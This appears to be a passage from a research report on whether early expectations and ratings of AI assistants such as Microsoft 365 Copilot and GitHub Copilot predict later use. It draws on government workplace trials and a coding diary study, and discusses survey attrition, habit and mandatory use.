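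Researchers who want to test this need both ratings, and subtracting one from the other can mislead them. A rise from 3 to 4 and a rise from 6 to 7 give the same difference, but the second person thinks far more of the tool. *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use*, which surveyed 1,113 people at two points in time, used a more flexible kind of equation:

outcome = b₀ + b₁E + b₂X + b₃E² + b₄EX + b₅X²

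E is expected usefulness, X is experienced usefulness, and the outcome could be a measure such as satisfaction. If only the difference mattered, b₂ would be equal and opposite to b₁, and the last three terms would depend only on (X − E)². The full equation also allows the levels of the two ratings to matter, and allows large gaps to have a disproportionately large or small effect. The researchers found that a model of this kind, which accounts for both the size and the direction of the gap, explained people's responses well.

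### Workplace trials of AI assistants

Several governments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word and Excel. In the Australian government's 2024 trial, 1,556 people answered a survey before using Copilot and 831 answered one afterwards, but only 330 answered both, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*.

Those 330 started out optimistic and finished slightly more so, with 77% positive about Copilot. The agency's *Employee-related outcomes* interprets this as Copilot largely meeting their hopes. But the same people became less positive about most of the specific things they had expected it to do. Agreement that it would mean less time on email fell by 32%, and agreement that it would mean fewer meetings fell by 54%. Expectations had been lowest for these activities, so the falls may represent few people. If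 20% had expected fewer meetings, for instance, a drop of 54% would leave 9%. Of these specific ratings, only the one for the quality of people's work rose.

People may have stayed positive about Copilot overall because it did a few things well, such as summarising meetings, and they stopped caring that it didn't help with their email.

After the trial, 86% of people said they wanted to keep using Copilot, but only 32% said they had used it at least daily. Another 46% had used it a few times a week, 21% a few times a month and 1% not at all.

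Staff at the Australian Treasury were more disappointed. The department's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers 218 people who had Copilot for 14 weeks. Beforehand, 75% expected it to help with some of their work and 6% expected little or no help, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*. Afterwards, 38% said it had helped with some of their work and 59% said little or none. Most reported using it no more than two or three times a week.

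The Australian Treasury suggests that unrealistic expectations may have reduced use of Copilot, because some staff were so discouraged that they gave up. This fits expectation-confirmation theory. But Copilot also performed worse than other AI tools the staff had tried, partly because of the department's security restrictions, so they might have abandoned it whatever they had expected. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare people who found Copilot equally useful but started with different expectations. If expectations have their own effect, the people who expected more should use Copilot less.

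In a trial of coding tools, ratings moved the other way. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) studied engineers at a large software company, most of whom had little or no experience with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The researchers, three of whom worked at Microsoft, randomly gave some of the inexperienced engineers access for three weeks and asked others to go without. A third group, who already used Copilot regularly, carried on as before. Everyone rated AI coding tools at the start and end.

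Among engineers new to the tool, agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51 and agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" from 2.72 to 3.61, but trust did not change reliably. One engineer wrote that some suggestions had led down the wrong path but had still been good for thinking about the problem differently.

Engineers with the new tool also became more likely to agree that they had a unique set of technical skills, and their average rating rose from 4.22 to 4.46. But the average for engineers without the tool rose from 4.23 to 4.46, so using AI was probably not the cause. Butler and colleagues suspect that all the news about AI at the time had made both groups think about what AI could not do.

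The next table sets out the three trials that collected ratings at the start and end.

| Trial | Ratings before | Ratings after | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government | Optimistic overall | 77% positive overall, but less positive about most activities | 32% at least daily, by survey |
| Australian Treasury | 75% expected help with some of their work | 38% had help with some of their work | Mostly two or three times a week or less, by survey |
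| Coding tools | Usefulness 2.93 | Usefulness 3.51 | On 56% of the days engineers described, by diary |

All three relied on people's own reports of how much they used the AI. The diaries are probably the most accurate, since engineers filled them in the same day. The 56% figure includes regular users as well as the newcomers.

The UK's Department for Business and Trade did record use when it gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 1,000 staff from October to December 2024. A Microsoft dashboard showed what share of them were active each week, overall and in each program. The department collected opinions through a diary study, in which 32% of participants took part, and 72% of those who replied were satisfied (Department for Business and Trade, 2025). Because the dashboard showed only the share of active users, the department couldn't use it to tell whether the satisfied people were the active ones.

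Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports that 70% of the participants had volunteered and the department had picked the other 30% at random. Comparing the two groups gives a crude test of whether early enthusiasm predicts later use. If it does, the logs should show more activity among the volunteers over the following months.

A later trial at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions can't show whether early ratings predict later use, because it had no measurements from before staff received Copilot. Arzilli, Lynch and Page estimate in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* that users saved 19 minutes a day. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* lists the missing baseline among the trial's limits, and adds that the trial relied on self-reports and that the department did not hand out licences at random.

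None of these trials links a person's early ratings to a log of how much that person later used the AI. The coding trial came closest, with ratings from each engineer at the start and daily reports of use, but it was designed to study how beliefs changed, not whether they predicted use. Its automatic records covered output such as code changes and the time spent programming, not use of the AI. Researchers still have to rely on studies of word processors and email for a numerical estimate of how well early ratings predict use months later.

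### What weakens the link over months

Whether someone uses a tool depends on much besides their opinion of it. Before the coding trial began, Butler and colleagues asked engineers who had heard of GitHub Copilot but hardly used it for their reasons. The most common was being too busy (17% of responses), while 12% of responses were that it probably wouldn't work well and 10% were that the engineer didn't need it. Others mentioned installation problems or not knowing that they had access, and 6% of developers did not want to pay for it, although the company provided it free.

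Even after the engineers had the tool, circumstances affected whether they used it. Some spent whole days in meetings or worked in a programming language it did not support. About a quarter of those asked to use AI never did, and about a quarter of those asked to avoid it tried it anyway. The researchers left both groups out when they compared ratings before and after. That makes sense for measuring the effects of using AI, but people who had the tool and didn't use it are among the most informative for predicting use.

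Habit can increase or reduce people's use of a new tool. Participants in the Australian government's trial often forgot Copilot was there because little in their everyday programs reminded them of it. Once people are used to a tool, their past use may predict their next use better than their current opinion of it does, as in Lee's model of the pasteurisation plant.

Because of habit, an early rating can also predict later use even after the opinion behind it has changed. Suppose enthusiastic employees use an AI assistant ten more times than their colleagues in the first month, and 70% of any difference in use carries over from each month to the next. In the fourth month they will still use it about three more times than their colleagues, even if both groups have had the same opinion of it since the second month.

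When an employer requires people to use a tool, their ratings may not predict how much they use it. *Non-Discretionary Use of Information System and the Technology Acceptance Model*, by Ahmad and Basden, reviewed research on systems that staff must use to do their jobs and found the technology acceptance model limited in such settings. If a call centre makes every agent draft replies with AI, the number of drafts depends on the number of calls. An agent who dislikes the AI might rewrite every draft while a colleague sends them unchanged, and a log of drafts would show no difference between the two agents.

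People can feel pressure to use a tool even when no rule requires it. Butler and colleagues cite several studies in which the opinions of colleagues and supervisors affected whether people took up a new tool or method. Other people's opinions apparently didn't sway the business students in the word processor study, but those students had no manager tracking how often they used the program.

People who stop using a tool are also likely to stop answering surveys about it. Suppose 1,000 employees try an AI assistant and half like it after three months. If 60% of those who like it answer the final survey but only 20% of the others do, there will be 300 favourable answers and 100 unfavourable ones, and approval will appear to be 75% instead of 50%. In the Australian government's trial, about a fifth of those who answered the first survey also completed the last. The share who said they had never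 used Copilot was 1%, which may be too low for the same reason.

Missing survey answers can exaggerate approval and also hide a link between early ratings and later use. If most of the people who remain were enthusiastic from the start, their early ratings will be nearly identical and can't separate heavy users from light ones. Trials that recruit volunteers have this problem from the first day. Usage logs solve part of the problem because they still track people who stop answering questions, so a month with no activity is recorded as no use instead of missing data.

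Butler and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may need about 11 weeks with an AI assistant before they report being more productive. Their own trial lasted three weeks, so people who found the tool disappointing at the end might later have become regular users or stopped using it.

Unlike the word processors of the 1980s, AI tools can change a great deal between the two ratings. During the Australian government's trial, nearly a third of survey respondents said Copilot in Excel had not met their expectations, often because it could not complete what they asked or needed the data in a particular format. If an update fixed those faults, an accountant who had given Copilot a low rating in May might be using it every day by September. Her early rating would have predicted her later use poorly, even though it was a fair description of the version she rated.

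The reverse can happen if a company restricts its AI assistant for security reasons after staff have rated it. If researchers record which version people had at each rating and ask again after a major update, they can at least tell whether people changed their minds about the same tool or rated a different one.
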